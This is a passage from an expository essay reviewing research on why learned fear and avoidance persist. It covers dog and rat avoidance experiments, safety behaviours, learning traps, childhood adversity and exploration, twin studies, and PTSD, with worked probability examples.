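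In the most successful method in Wyrwicka's review, Elżbieta Fonberg let her dogs respond instead of blocking the response, but kept the signal on until a dog had gone 10 seconds without responding. Full extinction took 46 trials over four sessions. Wyrwicka concludes that Solomon and Wynne's two amendments cannot fully explain why the response lasts, and that it lasts because ending the signal makes the animal feel better. This is close to Mowrer's idea of relief, and the dogs did stop responding once it brought no relief. But the expectancy account can also explain the result, because a dog that finally paused for 10 seconds with the signal still on learned that doing nothing was safe.

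A more recent experiment on rats helps to explain why the glass failed. In *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model* (2020), rats trained for either 8 or 20 days to escape a shock by getting onto a platform. The experimenters then turned off the shock and blocked the platform with a barrier. When they removed the barrier, some rats in both groups went back to the platform. An hour later, they tested some of these rats again, still without the barrier. Those trained for 8 days now used the platform less, but those trained for 20 days did not.

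Some of these rats instead had their second test with the barrier back in the box, but in a different corner, where it blocked nothing. Here the rats with 20 days of training avoided less. They had apparently learned that there were no shocks when the barrier was present, which was true, since it had first appeared when the shocks stopped. They had no reason to think that the floor was also safe without it. Solomon's dogs may have drawn the same conclusion about the glass. If so, they had learned correctly from the evidence but applied it too narrowly.

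Some of the rats' behaviour is harder to explain in this way. When the experimenters took away both the barrier and the platform, the rats with 20 days of training spent an unusual amount of time where the platform had been, even though standing there could no longer protect them. That looks more like a preference that persists after the reason for it has gone, as in the actor-critic program, and longer training would be expected to strengthen such a preference. But the experiment does not rule out that the rats still thought of that corner as safe.

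### How common is such persistence?

How long learned avoidance lasts depends a good deal on the experimental setup, though the early papers give the impression that it is nearly permanent. Wyrwicka cites several studies in which the shock was weak and came long after the signal. The animals soon stopped avoiding, after several signals without a shock. Solomon used a strong shock and a short delay, which is near the other extreme.

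Sheynin, Beck and colleagues (2014), in *Acquisition and Extinction of Human Avoidance Behavior*, note that in rodents both the learning and the fading of avoidance also vary with sex and strain. Some rats never learn to avoid, because they freeze when they hear the signal. An experiment on persistence has to leave these rats out, so its results describe only the rats that learned to avoid.

A history of avoidance does not necessarily make fear harder to unlearn either. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* (2024) compared rats that could avoid shocks by stepping onto a platform with partner rats that could not control theirs. The researchers expected the first group to learn faster that the danger was over, since a sense of control might help, but they found no effect. The avoidance training lasted only two days, though, and Solomon's claims were about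 dogs that had practised much more. If the result holds more widely, avoidance preserves fear only when it happens while evidence that the danger has passed is available.

### A button that keeps a fear alive

People can say what they expect, so researchers can look for the second expectation directly. In *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs*, Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues (2009) paired neutral stimuli with electric shocks until participants feared the stimuli. They then taught the participants to press a button that prevented the shock. Next, they presented one of the feared stimuli repeatedly without shock, with the button available to one group but not the other. Finally, both groups saw the stimulus again with no button.

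The people who had gone without the button had mostly stopped expecting a shock, and their skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with arousal, had fallen too. Those who had used the button still rated a shock as likely and still had strong skin responses. Lovibond and colleagues call this protection from extinction. It is difficult to explain with the actor-critic program above, because the program's estimate of the signal rises towards zero as it goes on avoiding. The participants who had the button had kept their belief about what would happen if they did nothing, and it affected their responses again as soon as doing nothing was the only choice.

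The group with the button had also seen the stimulus without a shock, but they couldn't learn from this whether it was still dangerous, because pressing the button would have prevented the shock anyway. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a stimulus is still dangerous, meaning that a shock follows it three times in four unless she presses the button. If she has no button and sees the stimulus four times without a shock, her confidence should fall to about 3%, since a dangerous stimulus would produce no shocks in four trials only once in 256 cases. If she presses the button every time, she will see no shocks whether the stimulus is dangerous or not, so her confidence should stay at 90%. She has the same problem as the seller whose price produced equal sales under both demand curves.

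Psychologists call such a precaution a safety behaviour. It is meant to prevent a feared outcome, but it also hides whether the outcome would have occurred. The calculation suggests that a precaution should best preserve the expectation of danger when it rules out the threat completely. In both experiments of *Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?* (2018), a precaution that did so prevented people from learning that the threat had gone. The paper describes the wider evidence that safety behaviours hinder extinction as inconsistent. In therapy, the precautions are usually less complete. *The use of safety seeking behavior in exposure based treatments*, an analysis of 20 studies, found that average results favoured leaving them out.

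van Dis, Krypotos and colleagues (2022), in *Safety behaviors toward innocuous stimuli can maintain or increase threat beliefs*, tested whether a precaution can also keep alive a suspicion about something that was never dangerous. Their participants were students who saw squares of three colours. The first colour brought a shock on three trials out of four, and the other two never did. The students learned to cancel the shock by pressing a button whenever a light came on. Then, for half of them, the light came on with one of the harmless colours, four times in all. The other half saw the same colour four times with no light, and so no chance to press.

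In the final test, without the button, the students who had been pressing it thought a shock after the harmless colour much more likely than the others did. On average, their ratings had stayed where they were before the pressing started, while the other group's had fallen. But when van Dis and colleagues pooled their data with those of two earlier experiments, for a total of 213 people, they found that about a quarter of those who took the needless precaution had become more worried about the harmless stimulus, compared with almost nobody in the control groups. Perhaps these people reasoned that they wouldn't have been offered a button unless there was something to prevent.

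These results call for caution. The researchers tested 100 students and excluded 32, following rules from the earlier experiment. Nine of the 32, or 21% of the button group, were excluded because they had not pressed the button often enough for the harmless colour. The control group had no such rule because it had no button. People who skip a needless precaution are probably less worried, so removing them from only one group would make that group look more fearful. When the researchers put the excluded students back in, the groups still differed in the final test, but the difference in how their ratings had changed over time disappeared. Skin conductance did not differ between the groups, unlike in Lovibond's experiment. The study therefore gives reasonable support for an effect on what people say they expect, but less for an effect on their bodies.

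### Avoidance after the fear has gone

People often keep avoiding even after they have seen that nothing happens, so missing evidence is not the only problem. In Vervliet and Indekeu (2015), *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, people learned to avoid a shock and continued to avoid it after fear extinction. Wong, Wirth and Pittig (2022), in *Avoidance of learnt fear*, list several other experiments in which people returned to a precaution after a period in which they couldn't use it and no shock came.

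This may not be lock-in, though it looks like it, because pressing a button takes a person in a laboratory almost no effort. Like the girl's detours around dogs, such an easy precaution can be worthwhile even when the risk is very small, and a few safe trials can't show that the risk has gone. These people might do the same even if they knew everything, in which case their behavior wouldn't meet the test for lock-in. Experiments in which avoidance has real drawbacks are more informative. Wong and colleagues report that people often continue to avoid even when it comes to have such drawbacks. They also cite preliminary evidence that people with anxiety disorders accept these drawbacks more readily than others, even when there is no threat.

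Wong and colleagues describe an experiment in which one choice offered a better chance of a reward but also brought up a picture resembling the feared one. As people saw more of these pictures without a shock, they expected a shock less and avoided the pictures less, as they should if avoidance rests on a belief about danger. But in another experiment, people who had been through extinction still preferred a reward linked to a stimulus that had always been safe over an equally good reward linked to the once-dangerous one. Wong and colleagues suggest that they had come to dislike the stimulus, and that dislike fades less readily than fear, just as a person can stop expecting dogs to bite and still not like them. The participants lost nothing by this preference because the rewards were equally good, but it could lead people to pass up a better option because they dislike it.

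### Bees and learning traps

Learned avoidance can persist even without shocks. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, had 101 people play beekeepers online. The cartoon bees had two or six legs, stripes or spots, single or double wings, and antennae or none, which makes 16 varieties. The four varieties with a particular pair of features, such as six legs and stripes, were dangerous. On each turn a player saw a bee and decided whether to harvest honey from its hive. Honey from a friendly hive was worth 2 cents, a sting cost 10 cents, and staying away left the player's earnings unchanged.

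Suppose a player is stung by a striped bee with six legs, concludes that six-legged bees are dangerous, and avoids them all from then on. Half of the six-legged bees have spots and would have given her honey, but she never visits their hives, so she never learns that the pattern matters as well as the legs. This can happen without bad luck or any change in the bees, because she applied a fair warning about one kind of bee to too many others. A state in which a poor rule prevents the experience that would improve it is called a learning trap.

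In one round of all 16 varieties, a player who knows the full rule earns 24 cents, and one who harvests everything loses 16. A player caught in the trap, who avoids everything with six legs, earns 16 cents and is never stung. She is doing well compared with the early rounds when she was stung, and she has no way to know that she is missing 8 cents.

Rich and Gureckis split the players into two groups. Only one group found out, after avoiding a hive, whether it had been friendly. Each player made 64 choices and then took a test without feedback. The group that had always seen the outcomes chose correctly on 81.5% of test trials, and the other group on 71.5%. A player who perfectly followed a one-feature rule would have scored 75%.

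To check whether the second group's low accuracy only reflected more guessing, the researchers measured how closely each player's choices matched the better-fitting of the two one-feature rules. Someone stuck on one feature would match it 100% of the time, and someone using the correct rule would match it 75%, because the correct rule and the one-feature rule disagree about four of the 16 varieties. The average was 74% for the players who saw every outcome and 83% for the second group, so the second group seems to have relied more on a single feature.

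It is less clear how many people were trapped. When asked afterwards, 40.4% of the players who saw forgone outcomes picked the right two features, compared with 22.9% of those who didn't. Most people therefore missed the rule even with complete information, so the task must have been hard. With groups of this size, the difference between the two could also be due to chance. The two groups did not differ significantly in points earned on the test, partly because a few players with full information harvested almost everything and were stung a lot. Rich and Gureckis also remark that the plain hot stove effect, with a single unpredictable option, has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. One reason may be that people explore on purpose. In the first quarter of the game, players who could learn only by harvesting harvested more than the others.

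A computer model of how people learn categories fell into the same trap. In a test that would be awkward to run with people, the researchers gave one version of the model feedback on the same proportion of trials as the trapped version, but picked those trials at random instead of letting the model's choices determine them. This version had no more information than the trapped one, but its sample was more representative, and it did not get stuck. Another version, which could not learn to concentrate on some features and ignore others, also escaped the trap, although it took longer to learn which bees to avoid.

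The trap could be worse for people than for the model, which stores nothing when it avoids a hive. Rich and Gureckis cite evidence that people who get no feedback may remember the outcome they expected as if it had happened. Each hive they avoided would then count as another dangerous one. On average, players without full feedback thought that 35.8% of hives were dangerous, compared with 28.2% among players with full feedback. The true figure was 25%. The difference between the groups is again of borderline statistical significance, however.

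### Getting people out

Rich and Gureckis used the model to test two remedies. The first gave each variety of bee its own distinctive marks, so that the learner would treat it more as an individual and less as one of the six-legged bees. The second hid a randomly chosen feature on a quarter of the trials, so that a learner who relied on legs would have to use another feature when the legs were hidden.

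After 64 trials, the same number the human players had, the distinctive marks helped the model only slightly, and hiding features made it perform worse. After 320 trials, the version with distinctive marks did nearly as well as one that was given every outcome, and hiding features helped modestly. Both remedies slow the narrowing of attention, and this slowing makes the learner's decisions worse for a while.

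Real people have been harder to help. Open Forum's *Adult decisions can be child's play* (2025) describes Gureckis's past experiments as having had only limited success in keeping people out of such traps. The psychologist Brett Hayes, who works with Gureckis, plans to test whether people get stuck less when they work in teams. If someone has decided to avoid a stranger after one bad conversation at a party, a friend who knows the stranger better can correct that impression, whereas none of the dogs could learn from another dog that the shock was off.

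Children seem to get trapped less than adults. When Emily Liquin and Alison Gopnik (2022) gave children and adults an approach-or-avoid task of this kind, the children explored more, earned less and learned more. Hayes suggests that children's perception may be noisier, so they switch between options where an adult would settle on the first satisfactory one. Another possibility he mentions is that children may care more about finding out how things work and accept losing a few points or gold stars to do so.

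Noise and curiosity correspond to two methods that programmers use to make a learner explore. Noise works like picking at random now and then, and curiosity works like a bonus for options the learner has rarely tried. Researchers should be able to tell them apart by checking whether children return mainly to the things they know least about. A child also has more years ahead to use what it discovers, so a general habit of exploring would be worthwhile even if it loses points in a short game.

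### Which kind of being stuck

The bee experiment is the clearest case of missing evidence. Players who saw the outcomes of hives they had avoided did better, and the model recovered when its experience no longer depended on its choices. Evidence was also missing in Lovibond's experiment, although participants saw the feared stimulus many times without receiving a shock. While they had the button, they could not tell from what they saw whether the danger was over. Participants without the button learned normally.

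The dogs certainly had little evidence that the shocks had stopped while they were free to jump. The glass gave them some, but they changed their behaviour only where the glass was. This is closer to discounting evidence, because they still expected shocks in the open box, although a dog could reasonably have thought that the glass made the difference. The same applies to the rats that avoided less when they could see the barrier. People who keep pressing a button after the shocks have stopped may not be stuck if pressing it carries no penalty.

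Of the ideas in this work, Solomon and Wynne's suggestion that some fears can never be completely unlearned is the closest to a reduced capacity to learn. But it concerns one old fear, which a dog could keep while still learning new things as well as ever. The dogs and rats that changed their behaviour when a barrier appeared could clearly still learn. These experiments don't involve deliberate avoidance of change, because the participants were trying to avoid shocks and stings and had no reason to worry about how the experience might change their aims.

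## Whether habits learned in a harsh childhood persist into adult life

Solomon's dogs kept jumping for months after the shocks stopped, and Richard Ngo argues that people can do something similar for decades. In his May 2023 posts on fear, he writes that children learn above all how to stay safe and win the approval of the adults they depend on, because for most of human history a child who failed at either might die. Adults keep applying the conclusions they reached as children without re-examining them. A boy who cannot stop his father from shouting may learn that all he can do is give in, and at forty he may still give in to a boss who shouts, even though he could now answer back or leave the job.

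He never sees what would happen if he answered back, so he lacks evidence. In another of Ngo's examples, a girl has evidence but discounts it. She believes that people will love her if she is thinner, and when she loses weight and nobody treats her differently, she decides that she isn't thin enough yet. In another, someone takes a partner's untidiness as a sign of not being loved and responds with sarcasm. The partner grows resentful and the fear starts to come true, whereas the dogs had no effect on whether the shock was on.

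Ngo warns that this account is hard to falsify. Anyone can invent a story linking a bad experience to a later aim, and people sometimes remember childhood events that never happened. His confidence in the account comes mainly from psychotherapy techniques that have helped him and others, but he points out that a technique can work even if the theory behind it is wrong.

*Training Data and the Maladaptive Mind* (Farzulla, 2026) gives a more mechanical account, comparing childhood adversity to poor training data that spoils a neural network. Its examples of adversity are severe punishment, inconsistent treatment, a lack of good experiences and too few people to learn from. In one simulation, raising the penalty for an error ten-thousandfold increased a network's error rate on borderline cases from about 5% to about 48%, but its performance on cases unlike the punished one didn't get worse.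 The evidence from people is much weaker. Farzulla cites correlations of 0.07 to 0.10 between physical punishment and later problems in well-controlled studies, which would account for at most 1% of the differences between people. Poor training data also can't explain by itself why habits persist. A network usually corrects its mistakes if it is then trained on good examples, so there must be another reason, such as avoidance, why an adult would not.

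Testing Ngo's claim requires showing that adults with hard childhoods behave differently because of those childhoods, not because of genes or present hardship. It also requires showing that this behavior poorly suits their current lives.

### Picking apples after a hard childhood

Lloyd, McKay and Furl (2022), in *Individuals with adverse childhood experiences explore less and underweight reward feedback*, studied 145 adults, 47 of whom had been through four or more kinds of childhood adversity, such as abuse, neglect or having a parent in prison. Most of the 47 came from charities and support groups for survivors of trauma. Each participant picked apples from a tree on a screen. The tree gave fewer apples with every harvest, and the participant could leave at any point and wait several seconds to reach a full tree.

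A forager does best by leaving each tree at the right time. In an invented example, a tree yields 10 apples, then 8, 6, 4 and 2. Each harvest takes one unit of time and the walk to the next tree takes two. Someone who leaves after three harvests collects 24 apples in five units, or 4.8 per unit, compared with 4.5 for leaving after two harvests and 4.3 for staying for all five. If the walk takes four units, staying for a fourth harvest is better.

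The adults with more childhood adversity stayed longer, until fewer apples were left. Which group people were in accounted for about 2.7% of the variation in when they moved on, so if you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the harder childhood would stay longer about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if childhood made no difference.

Clearer Thinking's *Report #13* (2025) describes a repeat of the experiment with 146 people. The difference was in the same direction but smaller, accounting for 1.9% of the variation, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 9% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the finding did not replicate. This is only mild evidence against it, because a study of this size would have little better than an even chance of meeting the standard even if the original estimate were right. Simply pooling the two results gives a difference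 that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

Pooling assumes the original result is sound, however, and there are reasons to doubt it. Lloyd and colleagues registered a plan for one set of statistical tests but published a different set. When Clearer Thinking ran the planned tests on the original data, the groups differed reliably in the orchards where apples ran out fast but not in the richer ones. The adults with more childhood adversity may also have been under more stress when they were tested, which can itself make people explore less. And childhood adversity did not predict how many risks people said they took in everyday life.

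Lloyd and colleagues suggest that Clearer Thinking's repeat of the study may have included fewer people who had been in danger as children. It recruited from an online panel, where a high score might more often reflect neglect or a family breaking up. This explanation is plausible, but Lloyd and colleagues acknowledge that it still needs testing.

Another difficulty is that leaving a half-empty apple tree is not much like answering back to an angry boss. Nobody in the experiment had ever come to harm by leaving a tree, and the next one was sure to be full. Xu, Harms and colleagues (2023), in *Childhood unpredictability and the development of exploration*, gave children aged 10 to 13 two games to separate moving on from seeking information. One was a version of the apple game. In the other, the children saw three payouts from one slot machine and one from another, then chose between the machines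 either once or six times. Trying the less familiar machine is more useful with six choices, because the player can use what it reveals in later choices.

In a first group of 78 children and a second group of 84, those who described their lives as less predictable tried the less familiar machine less often, especially when they had six choices. They tended to repeat their last choice if it was the machine they knew better, whatever it paid, but they weren't more drawn to immediate rewards than other children. Unpredictability made no difference in the apple game.

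Xu and colleagues therefore have better evidence for reluctance to try the unknown than for reluctance to move on. The children they studied were still living at home, though, so the study cannot establish that the reluctance lasts into adulthood. The findings also depend on who describes the childhood, since parents' reports of bad events in the children's lives did not predict how much the children explored.

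The wider evidence is just as mixed. Giebler, Camacho Torres and colleagues, in *Exploration is associated with socioeconomic disparities in learning and academic achievement*, found that poorer adolescents in a group of 124 explored less. But *Family context, directed and random exploration profiles, and child socioemotional functioning* mentions research in which people who had faced adversity explored more, at least by choosing at random. The systematic review *How adverse childhood experiences get under the skin* covers 28 studies of how people with adverse childhoods behave when learning from rewards. Half of the studies found a weaker response to rewards.

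### Children who grew up in orphanages

Children who lived in orphanages show the clearest lasting effects of a bad start. The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed children whom British families adopted from very deprived Romanian institutions after 1989. Those who left within their first six months generally did about as well as children adopted within Britain. Many of those who stayed longer still had trouble paying attention as young adults and lacked the usual reserve towards strangers, though their early intellectual delays had mostly disappeared. A minority of those who stayed longer had no notable problems at any age.

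A trial in Bucharest randomly assigned children in institutions to foster care or to the usual arrangements. *Impact of Early Life Stress on Reward Circuit Function and Regulation* reports that living in an institution impaired children's ability to learn from rewards, and that good foster care starting between 6 and 33 months of age could restore it.

These results don't support Ngo's claim, because they show the effects of deprivation rather than of a learned response to danger. A child who learns to avoid an angry parent has drawn a conclusion from experience. An infant in a ward where the staff keep changing may have had no bad experience with any particular adult, but lacks the steady attention, and sometimes the food, that a developing brain needs.

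Adoption also forces unusually thorough evidence on children, who meet affectionate adults every day for years. If these children had only lacked evidence about adults, they should have caught up regardless of their age when they left the orphanage. Some did not, which suggests a reduced capacity to learn, or an injury. But the adoption study cannot separate an early window for learning that closes from harm that builds up, because children who left the orphanage later had also spent longer there. Some artificial networks have a comparable early window.

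### The case for continuous learning

Steven Byrnes doubts that childhood habits usually last. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he contrasts a "learn-then-get-stuck" view, in which children acquire patterns of thought and behaviour and keep them for life, with a view in which people keep learning and, at each age, settle into whatever feels rewarding in their present surroundings. On the second view, a boy who is meek at home because meekness works there may become less meek once he lives with friends.

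Byrnes first questions how much control parents have even during childhood. A parent can praise obedience a few times a day, and the praise may fail to encourage obedience or even annoy the child. But a child who enjoys defiant thoughts is rewarded by each one, perhaps thousands of times a day, and no parent can see it. Parents are therefore only one part of a child's learning environment.

His main evidence comes from twins and adopted children. Identical twins who grow up together share all their genes and a home, while fraternal twins share a home but on average only half of the genes that vary between people. If genes and upbringing simply add up, the similarity of identical twins is G + H, where G is the share of the differences between people that comes from genes and H the share that comes from the home. For fraternal twins, it is G/2 + H. Doubling the second figure and subtracting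 the first leaves H:

share due to the home = 2 × fraternal correlation − identical correlation

In the essay *Heritability*, Byrnes attributes roughly half of the differences in adult personality in rich countries to genes and little or none to the home. The rest comes from whatever siblings don't share, including luck and errors in personality tests. Test scores would fit this pattern if they had a correlation of 0.5 between identical twins and 0.25 between fraternal twins.

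The formula can mislead if genes act in combination, because fraternal twins share far fewer gene combinations than single genes. With a fraternal correlation of 0.2, for example, the home's share would be −0.1, which is impossible. Byrnes therefore relies more on adoption studies, in which adopted children who grow up together are barely more alike as adults than strangers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Myth* article adds that identical twins are about equally alike whether they grow up together or apart.

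This evidence also weakens the studies of adversity and exploration. Parents provide genes as well as a home, so a cautious or troubled parent might have a cautious child who would have turned out the same in another family. Byrnes considers childhood research worthless if it ignores this possibility. That is too harsh on a study that documents a difference and leaves its cause open, but it is fair when a study treats the difference as an effect of childhood. He is equally doubtful about people's own explanations, since some say they are liberal because their parents were, and others say they are liberal because they rebelled against conservative parents.

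Byrnes also points to rapid changes in culture. In the middle of the 20th century, for example, most American women stopped breastfeeding within a generation. This is good evidence that daughters do not simply copy their mothers. It is weaker evidence on whether a person unlearns a habit, since each of those women was choosing for the first time.

Byrnes argues that each new town, job or partner leads people to try behaviour that their childhood discouraged. By adulthood a person has had about 200,000 hours of experience, enough to try being honest and dishonest, sociable and solitary, and to find out which suits them.

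### What twin studies can miss

A serious harm can have almost no effect on these figures if it is rare. Suppose that one child in a hundred suffers abuse severe enough to raise adult anxiety by one standard deviation, which would make an average person more anxious than 84% of the population. The abuse would account for only about 1% of the differences in anxiety between people, because the other 99 children are unaffected. Twin and adoption studies can't reliably distinguish 1% from zero.

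Many such studies also include few badly treated children, and agencies try to screen adoptive parents. Byrnes accepts these limits and thinks it likely that extreme abuse or neglect can change what someone is like as an adult. He is open to the idea that less extreme treatment can too, and notes that adoption from a very poor country into a rich one raises adult IQ. So the twin studies are strong evidence against the idea that ordinary differences between homes shape adult personality, but they provide little evidence about the people in Lloyd's study, many of whom came from support groups for survivors of abuse.

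Some critics add that parents don't treat their children alike. If a father shouts at one son and not the other, the formula counts any effect of the shouting as something the brothers don't share. In some studies, observers found a correlation of only about 0.2 between how parents treated two siblings. If parental treatment caused 10% of the differences between adults, a correlation that low would add only 2 percentage points to the share attributed to the home.

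Byrnes replies that parents who are drunk or cruel with one child are likely to be worse than average with the others, so some shared effect should appear. But the arithmetic shows that this effect could be too small to notice. His stronger reply is that researchers have measured differences in how parents treat siblings and detected no effect on how the children turn out. He thinks that when parents treat a defiant child more harshly, the defiance often came first.

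### Behaviour that people never try

Byrnes returned to the question in an online exchange with a writer who had argued that childhood rewards train people into different styles of thinking. The writer agreed that adults go on learning, but thought they often choose surroundings that keep rewarding what they learned first. Someone who learns early that approval is the best reward may go into politics, where approval matters every day. The writer added that some activities become rewarding only after long practice. An adult who never learned an instrument faces years of sounding bad before playing is fun, while someone who learned as a child can just keep playing.

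Byrnes conceded that people can get stuck because they never try something. One of his examples was Churubusco, a small town in Indiana. Hardly anyone thinks of moving there without a connection to it, and a child who grows up there is far more likely than other Americans to live there as an adult. But he regards such cases as exceptions that mostly involve unusual places, jobs and hobbies, while the writer thinks they are closer to the rule. They may have had different kinds of behaviour in mind.

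One of Byrnes's arguments in the exchange is about adults dropping old pleasures, so it provides little evidence about whether they drop old fears. He says that if an activity a person loved in childhood becomes miserable, they will try it once or twice more and then stop. He also cites adults with depression, who lose interest in things they had enjoyed for years. In both cases, someone gives up an activity after bad results. The hot stove effect predicts this, but it also predicts that people will be much slower to return to something they gave up too soon.

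Whether a fear persists depends mainly on how often life forces a person to test it. The simulated learner needed five good results to recover from ten bad ones. A shy student may get five good results from parties in a single term, because friends insist and staying at home is dull. The man who gives in to shouting might meet an angry boss only once every few years, and each time he gives in, he learns nothing about what would happen if he answered back. Personality tests mostly measure common behaviour, such as going to parties, so they could miss a habit like his. If so, Byrnes could be right about personality and Ngo about some narrower habits.

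Testing whether people are safe may also change little. *Differential Associations of Childhood Abuse and Neglect with Neural Responses* cites research in which children of harsh or abusive parents were more likely to interpret friendly behaviour as unfriendly. Among the adults with anxiety or depression in its own study, those who had suffered more abuse had a weaker response to social rewards in the striatum, a brain region involved in learning from rewards. The paper suggests that the brain may be damping its response to avoid approaching people. But these adults may just get less pleasure from company, which would give them less reason to seek it even if they knew it was safe.

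Byrnes accepts that a few things people learn do persist. He thinks phobias sometimes last because encountering the feared thing feels bad even when nothing happens, so the person learns from each encounter to stay away. He says childhood accents persist because the learning rate in one part of the brain falls towards zero. Even so, accents sometimes change. The other writer, who moved from Australia to the United States at 25, reported that few people could now guess where the accent came from.

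### When it is best to learn early and change slowly

Keeping habits learned in a harsh childhood could also be a good strategy. *Early adversity and the development of explore-exploit tradeoffs* (Frankenhuis and Gopnik, 2023) proposes that early experience adjusts how readily people explore to suit the conditions they are likely to face later. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (Gopnik, 2020) argues that humans evolved a long, protected childhood because it gives them time to explore before they have to fend for themselves. A child without that protection may do better to stop exploring sooner and rely on what already works.

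It may make sense for early lessons to last. Suppose a girl's neighbourhood is either dangerous or safe, and she begins with no idea which. Each year gives her one clue, which is right 70% of the time. One sign of danger makes her 70% sure that the place is dangerous, a second makes her 84% sure and a third 93%. The fourth adds only about four points. After ten years of danger signs, she would need ten safe-looking years to return to even odds. She can still learn, and if neighbourhoods never change, she is right to change her mind slowly, because a few safe-looking years are more likely to be luck than a sign that the place is safe.

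If neighbourhoods have a 5% chance of changing each year, she should give old clues less weight. After the same ten years, three safe-looking years should lower her estimate of the danger to about 40%. How quickly she should change her estimate therefore depends on how well childhood predicts adult life. A girl who learns at the right speed for a stable world and then happens to move somewhere safe will be too fearful for years, even though she made no mistake. In this example she gets a new clue every year whatever she does, but if fear keeps her indoors, she may get none.

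It is unclear whether childhood conditions in the past predicted adult life well enough for habits learned early to remain useful. *What is the expected human childhood* concludes that children faced more threat and deprivation during human evolution than is typical in industrial societies, and that the amount varied greatly between places and periods. The paper argues that this variation favoured children who could adjust their development to local conditions. But if conditions also changed often within a lifetime, it would have been useful to keep adjusting as an adult.

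One study offers some support for the idea that exploring less can help. Armbruster‐Genç, Neil and colleagues (2024), in *Childhood maltreatment is associated with lower exploration and disrupted prefrontal activity*, compared 37 young people aged 10 to 16 whose maltreatment was on record with social services and 32 similar young people without that history. Both groups played a game in which one of two pirates had treasure, and the pirate more likely to have it sometimes changed. The maltreated group stuck more closely to the choice that looked better and won about as many coins as the others. Those who explored less tended to have fewer emotional problems about 19 months later.

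Armbruster‐Genç and colleagues suggest that exploring less may protect these children. The evidence is thin, because the measure of exploration covers only 46 of the 69 participants. The researchers excluded the other 23 because none of their learning models adequately described those participants' choices. The protection may also have come from some other strength that accompanied low exploration.

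Adaptive explanations can also be too flexible. Lloyd and colleagues expected adults with hard childhoods to rely more on the latest results, which makes sense if conditions keep changing, but found that they relied on them less. *Structural stressors, neurocognition in reward-related decision making and substance use risk* then suggests that playing down recent events may be the best strategy in a volatile environment. Either could be right, depending on the kind of instability. If the lasting daily changes in a parent's mood are about as large as the random fluctuations, the best learning rate for predicting that mood is about 0.62. If the lasting changes are only a tenth as large, the best rate is about 0.10. Researchers would need to know which kind of instability a child had lived with before they could call fast or slow learning an adaptation to it.

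## Beliefs about danger after trauma, and what changes them

Most people who live through an assault or a serious accident recover, but a minority develop post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). They have intrusive memories of the event, their bodies stay on alert, and they avoid reminders. PTSD is hard to explain with theories that trace anxiety to a future threat because, as *An investigation of whether patients with post-traumatic stress disorder overestimate the probability* points out, the trauma has already happened.

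In *A cognitive model of posttraumatic stress disorder* (2000), the psychologists Anke Ehlers and David Clark argued that PTSD lasts when people process the trauma in a way that leaves them with a sense of serious threat in the present. That sense comes partly from what they take the event to mean, such as "people cannot be trusted" or "I am inadequate", and partly from a memory of the event that is poorly connected to everything else they know. People with PTSD then try to reduce this sense of threat in ways that keep it going.

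### One belief followed through the cycle

Suppose a stranger attacks a man at a bus stop one night, and the man concludes that he will be attacked again if he goes out after dark. At first he stays at home, so he learns nothing about the risk. When he has to go out, he takes a taxi to the door, carries an alarm and watches everyone he passes. He gets home safely and credits his precautions, much as people in Lovibond's experiment could credit their button. The watching also strengthens his fear, because anyone who looks for menacing strangers will notice some people who seem menacing.

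A man who survived an attack hears footsteps outside his home and relives it. In Ehlers and Clark's model, the worst moment returns with the meaning it had at the time, "I'm going to die", and without the knowledge that he survived. *Cognitive therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder following critical illness* describes this as a memory that the person has not updated with what he knows now. He may try to push the memory away, or go over and over why the attack happened. According to the model, both keep the symptoms going.

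Even if he took no precautions, he would need many safe evenings to change his mind. Suppose he is 90% sure that each evening out carries a one-in-ten chance of attack, and 10% sure that the risk is close to zero. After 20 safe evenings he should still be about 52% sure of the higher risk, and after 40 about 12%. If the risk he fears is one in a hundred, 40 safe evenings should only lower his confidence from 90% to about 86%. Safe evenings are weak evidence against a rare danger, so he could avoid the dark for a long time without reasoning badly.

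Beierl, Böllinghaus and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive paths from trauma to posttraumatic stress disorder*, tested the model on people who had come to a London emergency department after an assault or a road collision. They measured beliefs, memories and coping strategies one month after the event, and symptoms at six months in 700 people. The one-month measures, together with gender and type of trauma, accounted for 52% of the differences in later symptoms. Symptoms at two weeks, together with the same two factors, accounted for 40%. Injury severity did not predict later symptoms.

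Negative beliefs were the strongest of the one-month predictors. People who scored one standard deviation above average on them later had symptoms about 0.39 standard deviations higher, other things being equal. Coping strategies mediated about half of this association, but precautions contributed little, with a coefficient of 0.09 compared with 0.20 for dissociation, a feeling of being detached or unreal. The thesis *Cognitive Mechanisms in the Onset and Maintenance of PTSD* lists safety behaviours among the under-researched parts of the model. The London results fit Ehlers and Clark's account, but they give only modest support to the idea that precautions keep PTSD going. They are also correlational, so some unmeasured trait could have produced both the beliefs and the symptoms.

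### When a safe experience confirms the fear

The man might also get plenty of evidence and fail to learn from it. Scott Alexander's 2021 essay on trapped priors starts from the idea that people perceive a blend of what they sense and what they expect. If someone fears dogs strongly enough, an hour in a room with a calm dog is terrifying, and the experience makes the fear grow. Alexander thinks an emotionless program could get stuck in a similar way, but he suggests that strong emotion makes this more likely because people take in less detail from an experience they can hardly bear.

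Some of his readers objected that correct reasoning can't do this. Suppose a woman is 99% sure that a dog is dangerous, and it does something that friendly dogs do four times as often as dangerous ones. Her odds that the dog is dangerous should fall from 99:1 to 99:4, which makes her 96% sure. Three more independent signs of the same strength would bring her to 28%. A strong expectation means she needs more evidence to change her mind, but it can't turn a sign of safety into a sign of danger. To become more afraid, she has to count her expectation twice, first when she judges this dog and again when she treats that judgement as new evidence about dogs.

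Alexander admits he doesn't know why the brain would make this mistake, but others have suggested explanations. One is that people remember their conclusion but forget how sure they were of it. If the woman has judged 99 of the last 100 dogs dangerous and is 96% sure about the next one, she should add 0.96 to her count of dangerous dogs, which lowers the proportion from 99% to 98.97%. If she records the dog simply as dangerous, the proportion rises to 99.01%. The difference is tiny, but it means each friendly dog raises her estimate of the danger when it should lower it.

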